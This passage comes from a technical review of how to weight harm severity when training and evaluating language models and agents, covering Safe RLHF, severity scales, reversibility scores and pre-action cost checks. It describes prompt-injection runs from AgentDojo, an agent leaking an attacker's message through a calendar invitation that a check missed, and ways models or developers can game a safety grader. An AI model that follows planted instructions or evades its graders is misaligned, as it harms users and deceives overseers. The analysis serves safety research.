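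The evidence on the rarest outputs is thin. As a further check on the smaller model, the researchers compared average returns over the worst 0.01% of answers, which is only five of the 50,000 test answers in each run. They also attacked the models with automatically optimised prompts. RePULSe seemed to lower the attacks' success rate, but the test used only ten harmful requests.

The advantage also depended on how long the models trained. The main experiments used a strong penalty for moving away from the original model, which left the baselines little to gain from their extra updates. With weaker penalties, RePULSe fell far behind baselines that had twice as many updates. Zhao and colleagues expect it to overtake them with enough training, but they lacked the computing power to test this.

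A safer starting model could make the method less effective, because the sampler has to encounter some bad outputs before it can learn to produce more, and a safer model might almost never make a destructive call. The sampler is also a model trained to misbehave, and the researchers warn that a capable one could do serious harm if someone stole or released it. For tool calls, the program would have to run the sampler's commands in an isolated system or score them without running them.

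Reward also guides the search, and it may not match the damage. On ordinary prompts, the sampler in the smaller experiment tended towards nonsense, which earns a low reward but harms almost nobody. In the earlier login example, the sampler would favour the safe repair with a clumsy report over the deleted database, because the repair had the lower reward. To find destructive commands instead, it would need a severity score for each output it tries.

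## Rating severity and turning ratings into weights

Every method that builds severity into training needs a number for how bad each output would be. Human and automated raters usually give a level instead, such as "minor" or "severe". Levels rank outputs, but an objective that adds up harm also requires a ratio for how many minor errors are as bad as one severe error. Few published scales include evidence for that ratio.

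### Grading an agent's actions

*Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (Owiredu-Ashley, 2026) proposes a severity scale for agents that use tools. The scale grades what the agent did and ignores what the agent wrote about its intentions. The grade depends on three properties of the action. An action is reversible if the system offers an operation that restores the earlier state. Its scope is wide if it reaches another person, an outside address or shared data. It expands privilege if it gives someone lasting access or new powers.

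| Level | What the agent did |
|---|---|
| L0 | Nothing harmful |
| L1 | Attempted a harmful action, but a control blocked it |
| L2 | Completed a reversible action that affects only the user |
| L3 | Completed an irreversible action that affects only the user |
| L4 | Reached another party, an external address or shared data |
| L5 | Expanded someone's privileges |
| L6 | Completed a chain of harmful actions of increasing severity |

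A short program assigns the levels by looking up each tool in a hand-written table. In the simulated office that Owiredu-Ashley used for testing, 14 of the 24 tools only read data and always get L0. Deleting a file counts as irreversible because the simulated drive has no restore function. For an email, the program checks the recipient's address. An action gets the highest level it qualifies for, and a run gets the level of its worst action, or L6 if the actions escalate.

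The tests used AgentDojo, a benchmark that hides malicious instructions in the emails and files an agent reads. The program graded 410 runs. Three language models from different companies then graded 188 of those runs from a plain description of the tool calls, without the program's labels. Their grades matched the program's in 86%, 90% and 97% of those runs. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, was 0.91 among the three models.

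This agreement is high, but the sample made the task fairly easy. Half of the 188 runs were harmless. By the paper's counts, 79 of the 94 harmful runs were at L4, 11 at L3, three at L6 and one at L5. The alpha therefore mostly measures whether the models can tell a harmless run from one in which the agent sent something to an outsider.

All three models gave L4 to the three L6 runs, in which the agent sent data to an outsider and then deleted something. Owiredu-Ashley treats this as a shared blind spot. But the paper's own tool table lists the email as L4 and the deletion as L3. Severity therefore falls from the first step to the second, and L4 is a defensible rating under the written rule.

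The order of the levels is also debatable because the scale ignores the amount of damage. Deleting the user's only copy of ten years of accounts is L3, while giving an outsider access to a lunch menu is L5. The program also counts an action only if it advances the goal of a planted instruction, so an accidental deletion like the one at PocketOS would get L0.

### Severity levels for chat answers

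*PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2024) presents a dataset of 265,000 question-answer pairs. Each unsafe pair has one of three severity levels, based on how far the harm would spread and who would have to deal with it.

- *Minor* harm is brief and affects individuals, who recover without outside help.
- *Moderate* harm usually breaks the law. It can hurt a person badly or affect a group to a limited extent, and it calls for professionals or the authorities.
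- *Severe* harm affects whole groups widely and for a long time, and the response needs national or international resources.

Twenty-eight annotators and an AI system assigned the labels together, and Ji and colleagues say this collaboration made the labels more consistent. They then trained a classifier to predict the levels, and its results give an indirect idea of how clear the boundaries between them are.

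| Level | Share of pairs at this level that the classifier found | Share of its predictions of this level that were right |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | 47% | 52% |
| Moderate | 85% | 77% |
| Severe | 64% | 71% |

The classifier missed more than a third of the severe pairs. This figure measures its agreement with the labels, so some of the misses may be classifier errors and others may come from inconsistent labels.

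Ji and colleagues also trained a cost model, which scores how harmful an answer is. Its loss uses a label that marks each answer only as harmful or harmless, so a dataset can contain severity levels that have no effect on the weights in training.

### Whether an action can be undone

*POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) rates only reversibility, before the agent acts. A *curator*, someone who knows the tools, records what would undo each tool's effects. The program turns these records into a score between 0 and 1.

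| What the curator recorded | Score |
|---|---|
| Another tool reverses the action exactly | w |
| The action is reversible while some condition holds | w if the condition holds now, otherwise 0 |
| Another tool makes up for part of the effect | w × (1 − loss) |
| The action uses something up for good | 0 |
| The action has an effect outside the system | 0 |

Here w is the curator's confidence in the record, and "loss" is a number the curator chooses for what remains after the repair, such as a cancellation fee. A sequence of actions gets the score of its least reversible step. In the main experiments, the program blocked any action with a score below 0.80. The approved actions had only four different scores, from 0.81 to 1, so the scale was coarser in practice than it looks.

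The experiments covered simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telecoms company, with six agents. Blocking improved the average task reward in 8 of the 18 combinations. In the shop it usually lowered the reward, for one agent from 0.455 to 0.213. The program often blocked returns and exchanges there because they have effects outside the system. But a customer who is entitled to return a pair of shoes isn't harmed if the return can't be undone. Reversibility is one part of severity, and Kang and colleagues say that their score measures neither the overall safety of an action nor whether the user authorised it.

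### From an order to a ratio

Suppose model P makes 40 minor errors and 1 critical error on a test, while model Q makes 5 minor errors and 3 critical ones on the same test. If one critical error is as bad as W minor ones, P's total is 40 + W and Q's is 5 + 3W. The totals are equal when W is 17.5.

| Weight of a critical error | Total for P | Total for Q | Better model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45 | 20 | Q |
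| 10 | 50 | 35 | Q |
| 25 | 65 | 80 | P |
| 1,000 | 1,040 | 3,005 | P |

Raters could agree perfectly about which errors are critical and still have no idea which model is safer.

Sometimes the order is enough. Let w_k be the weight of level k, with w_0 = 0, and let N_k be the number of errors at level k or above. The total harm is then

$$\sum_{k} \left(w_k - w_{k-1}\right) N_k$$

If the weights rise with the level, every difference in brackets is positive, so a model with fewer errors at or above every level is better under any such weights. Neither P nor Q meets this condition, because P has fewer critical errors (1 against 3) but more errors in total (41 against 8).

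The same problem arises in Owiredu-Ashley's results. One defence against planted instructions, called spotlighting, marks outside text so that the agent can tell it apart from the user's requests. When spotlighting was used with GPT-4o mini, runs at L4 fell from 30 out of 50 to 24, runs at L5 or L6 rose from 1 to 3, and runs at L3 stayed at 4. Owiredu-Ashley stresses that the worst cases became more frequent. If an L5 or L6 outcome is W times as bad as an L4 outcome, total harm rose only if 24 + 3W exceeds 30 + W, which requires W to be above 3. The scale doesn't specify this ratio, and a change from one run to three could easily be chance.

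Machine translation has a severity scale with set ratios between error weights. *Experts, Errors, and Context* (Freitag, Foster and colleagues, 2021) gives a minor error a weight of 1 and a major error a weight of 5. A minor punctuation error gets 0.1, and a segment so garbled that a rater can't pick out the separate errors gets 25. To choose the weight for major errors, the team tried values from 1 to 10 and checked how stable the ranking of translation systems was when they resampled the data. A weight of 5 gave the best balance between keeping the ranking stable and distinguishing between systems.

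That is a sensible way to design a ranking, but it does not show that a major error does readers five times as much harm as a minor one. In the general standard behind the scale, the recommended weight for a major error is 10. Many versions of the scale also have a "critical" level above "major". Freitag and colleagues dropped it because its definition often depends on the context, and they expected raters to apply it subjectively. The omission matters little for ranking news translations, but a developer who wants to prevent catastrophic outputs needs a separate weight for critical errors.

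*Recursive Governance* (Narayanan and Nagaraj, 2026) proposes weights for tools as part of a risk score for AI agents in banks.

| Type of tool | Weight |
|---|---|
| Reads internal data | 0.5 |
| Reads external data | 1.0 |
| Makes reversible changes | 2.5 |
| Makes irreversible changes, such as wire transfers | 5.0 |

The paper gives no data or derivation for these numbers. By these numbers, a tool for wire transfers is as risky as ten tools for looking up internal records. If the deletion in the batch of four examples were also only 10 times as bad as an ordinary wrong answer, the tool call's expected harm would be 0.5, less than that of the mislabelled chat answer or the poem.

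Narayanan and Nagaraj add up the weights of an agent's tools and cap the sum at 20. Without the cap, an agent that indexes documents with 60 read-only tools would score 30 and look more dangerous than one that executes trades. But four irreversible tools also reach 20, so the indexer gets the same score on this part as an agent with four ways to move money. A separate rating of the agent's possible impact is then needed to distinguish them.

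The two researchers tested the system on a simulation with 17 invented agents. Such a test can check that the formulas behave as intended, but it can't show whether the weights match the losses a bank would suffer. They say a real institution should calibrate the cap on its own operational data, and the weights seem to need that calibration at least as much.

A finer rating scale would not provide the ratios either. The 40 air traffic controllers rated errors from 0 to 10, but the question did not specify that an 8 meant twice as much damage as a 4.

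### Disagreement among raters

Trained professionals disagree about severity even when they use the same written scale. Freitag and colleagues hired six professional translators for each of two language pairs. Each translator rated about the same number of segments from every system, so their average scores should have been close. The averages were within about 20% of the overall mean for English to German and within about 30% for Chinese to English. The harshest Chinese–English rater averaged an error score of 6.27, and the most lenient averaged 3.50. For fluency errors alone, the highest average was more than three times the lowest.

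When researchers compare two systems, much of the difference in raters' harshness cancels out if the same people rate both, as Freitag and colleagues recommend, but it does not cancel out in training. If one rater is 1.8 times as harsh as another, the examples that rater grades get 1.8 times the weight for reasons unrelated to their content. If all raters graded a shared set of examples, a developer could measure these differences and correct for them.

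Disagreement between raters matters more when the ratios between weights are large. Suppose the levels minor, major and critical have weights of 1, 30 and 1,000. Two raters who differ by one level then assign weights that differ by a factor of about 30. A statistic such as Krippendorff's alpha can still be very high, because it counts a one-level difference as a small disagreement.

Adding raters reduces random differences but not mistakes they share. Crowd workers had rated the Chinese–English systems before the professionals did, and across systems their scores correlated negatively with the professionals' scores. The method may explain part of the gap, since the crowd workers compared each translation with a reference translation and did not see the Chinese original. Still, a few raters with the relevant expertise are much better than a large panel without it.

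### The same command on different systems

If a severity weight depends only on the text of a command, it averages the harm over all the systems where the command might run. Suppose a deletion command appears in 1,000 training examples. In 990 of them it runs on a test system and does no damage, and in the other 10 it destroys live data, causing 1,000 units of harm each time. The average severity is 10, which is a hundred times too low for the live systems and too high for the test systems, where it trains the model to hesitate over a harmless command.

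Owiredu-Ashley acknowledges the problem and says the table of tools needs redoing for each environment. In the simulated office, adding text to a file is irreversible because the drive keeps no old versions. On a drive with version history, the same action would be reversible and its level would drop from L3 to L2.

POLAR's program reads the current state of the database before it scores an action, so the same tool can get 0.99 in one situation and 0 in another. But the program uses only what the database contains and what the curator wrote down, so it could have missed the token's permissions at PocketOS, for example.

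The practical remedy is to store these facts with each training example. A rater who sees that a command ran on a live system, with a token for the whole account and no separate backup, can rate its severity realistically. The developer also has to give the model the same facts, or a way to look them up. Otherwise, training will average the effects of examples that have identical text but very different weights.

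### Harms without an upper bound

A scale from 1 to 5 caps severity ratings, although damage has no upper limit. The worst outcomes can be thousands or millions of times as bad as an ordinary error, and the choice of cap can determine the result.

Suppose an agent causes harms of severity 10 with probability 1/10, of severity 100 with probability 1/100, and so on. Each level adds 1 to the expected harm, so the expected harm is 3 if the severity scale stops at 1,000 and 6 if it stops at 1,000,000, even though the agent is the same.

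If severity rises faster than probability falls, the top level contributes the most to the total. With severities of 100, 10,000 and 1,000,000 and probabilities of 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001, the levels contribute 10, 100 and 1,000, so the highest accounts for 90% of the total. Raters also have the fewest past cases to guide them at this level, so a severity-weighted objective would depend mainly on its least reliable rating.

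A cap on the weight prevents this, and both the translation scale and the bank score have one. Freitag and colleagues count at most five errors in a segment, so a segment can't score worse than 25. But a cap gives the same weight to all harms above it. With a cap of 1,000 units, an agent that deletes one company's database gets the same penalty as an agent that deletes the databases of 500 companies in a single command, so training doesn't steer the agent toward the smaller accident.

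Using the logarithm of severity preserves the order of harms above the cap but makes the ratios between them much smaller. On a base-10 scale, a harm of 1,000 units counts as 3 and a harm of 1,000,000 units as 6, so two of the smaller harms would get the same total weight as one that is a thousand times larger.

### Severity and likelihood

Expected harm multiplies severity by probability, so the severity rating must not include the probability. An outcome that would cause 1,000 units of harm and has a probability of 0.001 contributes 1 unit to expected harm. If a rater lowers the severity to 1 because the outcome is so unlikely, the low probability is counted twice and the contribution drops to 0.001.

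Some published scales combine severity and likelihood. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), for example, grades a model's answers on four levels of harm, based on how severe the content is and how likely it is to cause real-world damage. This can be useful for summarising how badly a model fails, but the definitions overlap. "Negligible" includes any harm that is extremely unlikely, and "high" includes any answer whose worst-case severity is high, so a catastrophic but extremely unlikely harm fits both.

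*Safe for Whom?* (2025) uses separate seven-point scales for severity and for the likelihood that a particular user comes to harm. Advice to take on a large debt, for example, is far more likely to hurt someone with no income. Multiplying the two ratings would not give expected harm, because a trivial harm that is virtually certain and a catastrophe with a negligible chance would both score 7.

For chat answers there is a further probability to consider, because an answer does damage only if someone acts on it. The full expression is

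$$H_\theta(x) = \sum_{y} p_\theta(y \mid x)\; P(\text{acted on} \mid x, y)\; s(x, y)$$

The middle factor is close to 1 for a tool call that a program executes immediately, but it may be tiny for instructions that require a laboratory.

In *Expected Harm*, Chen, Tam and colleagues (2026) studied this middle factor. They define expected harm as the product of severity and the likelihood that a user could carry out what a response describes, leaving out the model's own probability of giving the response. To estimate the likelihood, they had a language model rate each harmful request's *execution cost*, which covers the expertise, equipment and time a person would need and the legal obstacles. People checked a sample of the ratings. A higher execution cost means a lower likelihood, but the rating is again a level, not a probability.

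Chen and colleagues then examined which harmful requests models refuse in the test set Sorry-Bench. Among requests with a severity of 3, one of OpenAI's open models complied with 34.4% at the lowest execution cost, 6.9% at the next level and none at the highest. The model was thus most reliable at refusing the threats that few people could carry out, a pattern they call "inverse risk calibration". They also found that harmful requests in two large collections of real conversations had low execution costs, averaging 1.35 and 1.13. The costs in standard safety benchmarks were about one and a half times as high.

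The coarse severity scale may partly explain the result. Requests with the same severity rating can still differ in how harmful they are, and a plan that needs rare materials is probably more harmful on average than one that needs none. If so, the model was partly responding to differences in severity that the ratings missed. Chen and colleagues also found that, in the models' internal activations, refusals were related to severity but not to execution cost, which fits this explanation.

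Whether a developer should correct for this pattern depends on the aim. Weights based on severity alone would put the most pressure on the gravest threats, however few people could carry them out. *Light Alignment Improves LLM Safety via Model Self-Reflection with a Single Neuron* (2026) deliberately favors severity. It rates severity separately from actionability, which is how readily someone could act on the content, and gives severity the most influence on the final score, on the grounds that severity limits how much harm is possible. That is a reasonable rule for deciding when to be cautious, but reducing total damage also requires giving weight to common, easily executed harms.

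### Learning to satisfy the grader

Once a severity grade affects training, the model learns whatever lowers the grade, including harmful behaviour that the grader fails to detect. A case from Owiredu-Ashley's tests shows how a check can miss harm. One defence removed the agent's tool for sending email, and the share of successful attacks fell from 40% to zero, according to the benchmark's own check. But in one of the 55 runs with this defence, the agent invited the attacker's address to a calendar event and put the attacker's message in the invitation. The check covered only emails, so it recorded a successful defence.

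Nobody had trained the agent to avoid the check. However, if a developer had used the check as a training penalty, the penalty would have applied to the email but not the invitation, so training would have favoured the invitation. The severity program closes this particular gap because it looks for the attacker's address in every tool that can change something.

The three language models that graded the runs gave L4 to an agent that sent data to an outsider and then deleted something, the same level as for sending the data alone. A penalty based on their grades would therefore be no higher with the deletion than without it, even if the deletion removed the evidence.

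People can also exploit a grader. Narayanan and Nagaraj's score counts the tools an agent has registered. A developer who merged four irreversible tools into one general-purpose "admin" tool would lower that part of the score from 20 to 5 without changing what the agent can do.

A partial defence is to evaluate the trained model with a different grader from the one used in training. It also helps to have people inspect a sample of the actions that got *low* grades, because harm that the grader misses will be among them.

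### Choosing weights under uncertainty

Developers can get ratios from experts by asking about trade-offs, such as "How many wrong answers in a chat would you accept to prevent one deleted database?" Asking experts to rate severity from 0 to 10 gives only an order. Developers can also ask what chance of losing the database would be as bad as one certain wrong answer. If an expert says 1 in 1,000, losing the database gets 1,000 times the weight of a wrong answer. Where records exist, the hours or money lost in past accidents are a better basis for the ratios, as in Elkan's credit-card example.

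Experts will give very different ratios, and the resulting weight depends on how the developer combines them. Suppose three experts say a deletion is as bad as 10, 100 and 1,000 wrong answers, for an average of 370. If the developer instead asks what fraction of a deletion one wrong answer is worth, the same experts say 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001. The average is then 0.037, which makes a deletion only as bad as 27 wrong answers. The geometric mean gives 100 either way, although it reduces the influence of the expert who rates deletions as most severe. The range, from 10 to 1,000, is probably more informative than any of these averages.

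A developer can then test how much the uncertainty matters. Kang and colleagues did this for POLAR by trying 58 settings of the numbers that represent losses after a repair. For the agent they tested, the change in task reward stayed within 0.053 of its value at the original setting, which is less than the experiment's statistical error. They caution that this doesn't show the numbers are correct.

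Two other results from the same study make the stability less reassuring, because they suggest it depends on what was varied and what was measured. On the airline tasks, a version that blocked almost every change to a booking raised the reward by 0.087, while the full version in that experiment raised it by 0.080. If blocking nearly everything works as well as careful grading, the exact grades can't matter much to the reward. The results were also more sensitive to the approval cut-off than to the losses. Raising the cut-off from 0.80 to 0.85 would have cut the share of airline decisions with at least one acceptable action from 37% to 18%.

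Reporting results over a range of weights avoids having to defend a single number. P and Q break even at a weight of 17.5. If the experts' range is 100 to 1,000, P is better throughout, so nobody needs to settle the exact weight. If the range is 5 to 50, it includes the break-even weight, and the results don't show which model is better.

The translation data contain both situations. In the English–German results, all three human translations had lower scores than every machine system for both major and minor errors, so their lead does not depend on the weights. Two machine systems, eTranslation and one from Tencent, were nearly tied.

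| Weight of a major error | eTranslation | Tencent |
|---|---|---|
| 5 (as published) | 2.33 | 2.35 |
| 10 | 3.52 | 3.52 |
| 20 | 5.88 | 5.82 |

Lower scores are better. The last two rows are calculated from the published scores for major and minor errors, assuming a garbled segment still counts as five major errors. eTranslation is slightly ahead at 5, the systems tie at 10, and Tencent is ahead at 20. Because the published scores are rounded, the true break-even point could be from about 6 to 18.

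Testing a range of weights takes little compute in an evaluation, where a program only has to add up the same errors again, but in training each weight requires a new run. A developer could train with weights of 10, 100 and 1,000 and publish the number of errors at each severity level for all three models. If the counts are nearly the same, the exact weight matters little for that model, perhaps because the network fits all its training data and the weights no longer have an effect. If the counts differ, the developer can compare how many minor errors each model makes for every critical error it avoids, and choose between the models on that basis.

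## Limits on harm in place of weights

A developer may not know how many wrong answers are as bad as one deleted database, but may still know how often a deletion is tolerable. Constrained training minimises the task loss while keeping the rate or expected cost of each kind of harm below such a limit, and the limit determines the weight on that harm. Some other methods always rank a safer answer above a more helpful one. Others leave the model unchanged and weigh the possible harm before each action an agent takes.

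### Ceilings and multipliers

With K kinds of harm, the problem is

$$\min_\theta \; L(\theta) \quad\text{subject to}\quad H_k(\theta) \le \varepsilon_k, \qquad k = 1, \dots, K$$

Here L is the average task loss, H_k is the rate or expected cost of harm k in the model's outputs, and ε_k is its ceiling. The usual way to solve such a problem is to add the constraints to the loss, which gives the *Lagrangian*:

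$$\min_\theta \; \max_{\lambda \ge 0} \; L(\theta) + \sum_{k} \lambda_k\left(H_k(\theta) - \varepsilon_k\right)$$

Each λ_k is a *multiplier*. The ceilings are constants, so for given multipliers the gradient with respect to the model's parameters is

$$\nabla L(\theta) + \sum_k \lambda_k \nabla H_k(\theta)$$

This is the gradient of a loss with a penalty of λ_k on harm k, so the multiplier acts as a severity weight. The difference is that the program adjusts it during training:

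$$\lambda_k \leftarrow \max\left(0,\; \lambda_k + \eta\,(\hat{H}_k - \varepsilon_k)\right)$$

where Ĥ_k is the current estimate of the harm and η is a step size. If η is 0.5, the harm rate is 15% and the ceiling is 10%, the multiplier rises by 0.025 at each step. It falls once the rate drops below the ceiling. If training settles, either the harm is at its ceiling or the multiplier is zero.

In an invented example, an agent can avoid deletions by being more careful, but loses some reward by doing so. Its best possible average reward at a deletion rate h is 1 − 0.02 ln(0.05/h). The multiplier settles at the slope of this curve, 0.02/h.

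| Ceiling on the deletion rate | Average reward | Final multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.968 | 2 |
| 0.1% | 0.922 | 20 |
| 0.01% | 0.876 | 200 |

At the lowest ceiling, one more deletion counts as much as 200 fully successful tasks. The multiplier depends on the ceiling and on how much reward the agent must give up to meet it, not on the damage a deletion does, so it would be the same if the deletions removed only scratch copies.

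### Safe RLHF

Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) applied this method to a language model in *Safe RLHF*, and several later papers build on their algorithm. Annotators compared pairs of answers twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. They also labelled each answer as safe or unsafe, where safe meant posing no risk in any of 14 categories, from insults to terrorism. The researchers trained a reward model on the helpfulness rankings and a cost model on the harmlessness rankings and safety labels. A cost score of zero separates safe answers from unsafe ones.

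The team first wrote the constraint so that every answer had to have a cost of at most zero. Reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee that, so they limited the average cost instead:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[C(x, y)\right] + d \le 0$$

The constant d sets how far below zero the average cost must be. Because the limit applies to the average, very safe answers can make up for harmful ones. With d = 3, a model would meet the limit if a tenth of its answers had a cost of 10 and the rest had a cost of −5, since the average would be −3.5.

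Training alternates between updating the language model and updating the multiplier. The multiplier's update works on its logarithm, which keeps it positive:

$$\ln\lambda \leftarrow \ln\lambda + \alpha\,\lambda\left(\mathbb{E}[C] + d\right)$$

With α = 0.04, a multiplier of 1 and an average cost 2 units above the limit, the multiplier rises by about 8%.

The part of the cost model's loss that uses the labels trains the cost to be the log-odds that an answer is unsafe, so a cost of 6 means an estimated 99.75% probability that the answer is unsafe. The cost therefore doesn't measure damage, and an obvious insult can get a higher cost than a subtle dosing error. The rankings may add some information about severity, because annotators judged which of two answers was more harmful.

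After three rounds of training, the share of harmful answers from Alpaca-7B, a small chat model, fell from 53.08% to 2.45% on the team's own test prompts. Human evaluators also found the final model more helpful. Each round included new preference data, and from the second round researchers added prompts from successful attacks on the model, so the constraint does not explain the whole improvement.

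In a better test of the multiplier, Dai and colleagues compared it with seven fixed weights on the cost, from 0.01 to 100. Weights of 0.5 or less and of 5 or more improved one objective at the expense of the other, and they report that even the middle weights, 1 and 2, did worse than the adjustable multiplier. In theory, a fixed weight equal to the multiplier's final value has the same stationary points, so the multiplier's advantage probably came from finding a suitable weight or from changing the weight during training. The comparison may also have missed the best fixed weight, because it included none between 2 and 5.

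*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) returns to a fixed penalty and reports better results than Safe RLHF. Human evaluators judged answers to 200 prompts designed to get past a model's safety training. The model trained with Safe RLHF gave unsafe answers to 86 of them (43.0%), compared with 17 (8.5%) for the model trained with the fixed penalty. The newer method also changes how the cost model is built, so the result does not show that a fixed penalty is better in itself.

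Other successors changed the constraint or moved it out of training. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) points out that Safe RLHF gives no formal guarantee that the trained model meets its limit, and replaces the average with a limit that must hold with high confidence. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) leaves the model's parameters unchanged and applies the trade-off between reward and cost while the model generates its answer.

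### Errors in the harm score

The multiplier responds to the average harm score, so an error in that average shifts the limit that training enforces. If the scorer overstates the rate of harm by b, training settles where the true rate is ε − b. If it understates the rate, the model may exceed the intended limit ε without the multiplier rising.

*Safety as a Budget* (Han, 2026) shows this with a model that answers questions about images. The ceilings were 10% each for helping with harmful requests and refusing harmless ones. On harmless requests, the scorer's average refusal probability was 18%, although the labelled rate was only 2%. With that 16-point overestimate, the 10% ceiling corresponded to a true refusal rate of −6%, which no model can reach. The multiplier on refusals therefore kept rising and pushed the model to refuse less, which worked against the limit on harm.

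Han corrected the scorer's averages with a few hundred labelled answers. The rate of harmful answers to new adversarial prompts was 7.6% with the uncorrected scorer and 4.8% with the corrected one, averaged over three training runs. Standard training without limits gave 8.9%. The model trained with the corrected scorer refused slightly more harmless requests, 4.0% compared with 2.7%, in a test of 100 requests.

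The ceiling applies only to the prompts used in training. Another version, with a corrected scorer and a 5% ceiling, still gave harmful answers to 6.5% of the new prompts. On HADES, a benchmark that hides harmful intent in images, a model trained with a 10% ceiling gave harmful answers 12.8% of the time.

Han also found that a common step in reinforcement learning can cancel the multiplier. The training algorithm, GRPO, samples several answers to each prompt and compares their rewards. On a harmful prompt, the reward of an answer with harm score p is

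$$r = 1 - (1 + \lambda)\,p$$

Standard GRPO subtracts the group's average reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. Both the differences between rewards and the standard deviation contain the factor 1 + λ, so the division cancels it. In this setup the multiplier rose to between 3.2 and 4.7 with no benefit, and harm was 10.2%, higher than without a limit. The division would also cancel a severity weight that multiplies the whole reward for a prompt. Omitting the division, or standardising the reward and the penalty separately before weighting them, preserves the multiplier's effect.

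### A separate limit for each category

A single limit on average harm can hide large differences between kinds of harm. *aiXamine* (2026) evaluated many language models and found an average gap of 16.8 points between a model's best and worst categories in the safety alignment tests. A model could meet a limit on the average by improving in the categories where improvement is easy.

*Cat-DPO* (Yang, Nian and colleagues, 2026) gives each harm category its own constraint and its own margin in the DPO loss. The margin grows while the model produces unsafe answers in that category and shrinks once the model improves. The team tested the method on two language models against six competing methods and reported better average helpfulness and harmlessness, less variation in safety between categories, and a smaller gap between the best and worst categories.

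This should help with a severe category of harm in which the model often fails, but the margin depends on how often the model fails, not on how much damage each failure does. Suppose a model insults users in 10% of the relevant test cases, with a severity of 1, and gives lethal medical advice in 0.1% of them, with a severity of 1,000. The expected harm is 0.1 for the insults and 1 for the medical advice. If both categories had the same 1% ceiling, the margin would grow for insults and shrink for medical advice, even though the medical advice does ten times as much expected harm.

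*World Models as Adversaries* (2026), a study of motion planning, uses several safety multipliers whose sum is capped, and derives how they update. A safety measure gains relative weight if its violation is above the current weighted average, and loses it otherwise. A small violation in a grave category therefore loses weight to a large violation in a trivial one.

A much lower ceiling for medical advice would keep its constraint active, but an ordinary multiplier could still respond slowly. With a ceiling of 0.01% and a failure rate of 0.1%, the excess is 0.0009. At a step size of 0.5, the multiplier would need about 2,200 steps to rise from 0 to 1, and Han's runs had 80. A developer could divide the excess by the ceiling, so that a rate ten times the ceiling has the same effect in every category, but the ceilings would then determine how fast the multipliers rise relative to each other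 as well as the final limits.

### Strict priority for safety

Under strict priority, the safer of two answers always ranks higher, and helpfulness matters only when both are equally safe. No gain in helpfulness can make up for a loss of safety. This is called a lexicographic order because dictionaries sort words the same way, comparing second letters only when the first letters match.

*SPA* (Self-Priority Alignment; Huang, Wang and Zhang, 2026) trains models on pairs that follow this rule. The model writes several answers to a prompt, scores each for harmlessness and helpfulness, and then writes an improved answer. SPA keeps the answers only if the improved one scores higher than all the others on both measures and the scores don't vary too much. The model then trains on preference pairs formed from these answers in lexicographic order, without any human labels.

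GPT-4o scored the results, with higher scores being better.

| Model and test | Harmlessness before | Harmlessness after | Helpfulness before | Helpfulness after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, SafeRLHF | 9.62 | 9.90 | 5.23 | 7.14 |
| Mistral-7B, SafeRLHF | 8.83 | 9.76 | 7.53 | 8.39 |
| Llama-3.1-8B trained on SafeRLHF, tested on WildGuard | 8.22 | 9.29 | 6.11 | 5.26 |

Harmlessness and helpfulness scores both improved when the training and test prompts came from the same collection. On the unfamiliar WildGuard prompts, the Llama model became safer but less helpful. A version trained on the same kind of pairs with ordinary DPO scored 9.57 for harmlessness and 6.25 for helpfulness, so strict priority doesn't make a loss of helpfulness inevitable.

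When harmlessness takes strict priority over helpfulness, even a trivial difference in harm decides which answer is preferred. Suppose one answer about chest pain gives clear emergency advice in a blunt tone and scores 8 for harmlessness and 9 for helpfulness, while a vague but gentle answer scores 9 and 3. The vague answer is preferred, even if the patient stays home because of it. A severity weight could give tone very little influence here, which strict priority doesn't allow.

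The training weights can even favour the pair with the smaller difference in harm. Huang and colleagues add each answer's harmlessness and helpfulness scores and give a pair more weight when the totals are further apart. The chest pain answers total 17 and 12, a difference of 5. A safe refusal that scores 10 for harmlessness and 3 for helpfulness totals 13, while a dangerous answer that scores 2 and 9 totals 11, a difference of only 2. The published formula therefore gives this second pair less weight, although its answers differ by eight points in harmlessness and the chest pain answers differ by one.

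When the only labels are "safe" and "unsafe", training treats all harms as equal. SafeDPO reorders preference pairs so that a safe answer is always preferred to an unsafe one. Kim, Kim and colleagues, who developed it, report safety close to 100%, "at the cost of conservativeness". They tested it on Ji and colleagues' PKU-SafeRLHF data, which include severity levels, but the reordering rule ignores them.

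### Weighing harm before each action

An agent's software can also apply the limit when the agent acts, just as a cost matrix is applied at decision time. *CASEL* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that sits between an agent and its tools. For each proposed call, the program estimates the probability p̂ that the call is wrong and the consequence ĉ if it is, on a scale from 0 to 1. The consequence estimate combines a fixed severity for the tool with the size of the action, such as the number of records affected.

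The program can run the call, have it verified, test it in a sandbox, ask the user what they meant, request human approval or abstain. It chooses the mode m with the lowest total cost:

$$J(m) = \gamma_m\,\hat{p}\,\hat{c} + \text{cost}(m)$$

Here γ_m is the share of errors that remains after the check, and cost(m) covers computation and the user's time. The available modes depend on whether the action can be undone. For example, a sandbox is not an option for an irreversible transfer.

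An irreversible deletion might have a 20% chance of being wrong and a true consequence of 1. In the paper's basic settings, verification leaves 42% of errors and carries a penalty of about 0.02, while approval leaves 4% and carries a penalty of about 0.054. The simulation allows approval only if the estimated consequence is at least 0.55.

| Estimated consequence | J for running | J for verifying | J for approval | Choice | True expected harm |
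|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.200 | 0.10 | 0.06 | Approval | 0.008 |
| 0.5 | 0.100 | 0.06 | Not available | Verify | 0.084 |
| 0.02 | 0.004 | 0.02 | Not available | Run | 0.200 |

Halving the estimate makes the true expected harm about ten times as high. The last row resembles what could have happened at PocketOS if the token's owner had written the consequence table.

The team tested CASEL only in a simulation. Each of the 20 repetitions had 6,000 test tasks, with 20 actions per task. A "harmful task" had at least one failed action with a serious consequence. The methods in the table all used the same amount of computation and had the same checks available, except for the user's intent and abstention.

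| How the program chooses which actions to check | Harmful tasks | Average harm per task | Actions sent for approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| By probability of failure | 14.75% | 0.184 | 6.9% |
| By consequence | 4.38% | 0.136 | 13.8% |
| By probability times consequence | 5.82% | 0.120 | 12.6% |
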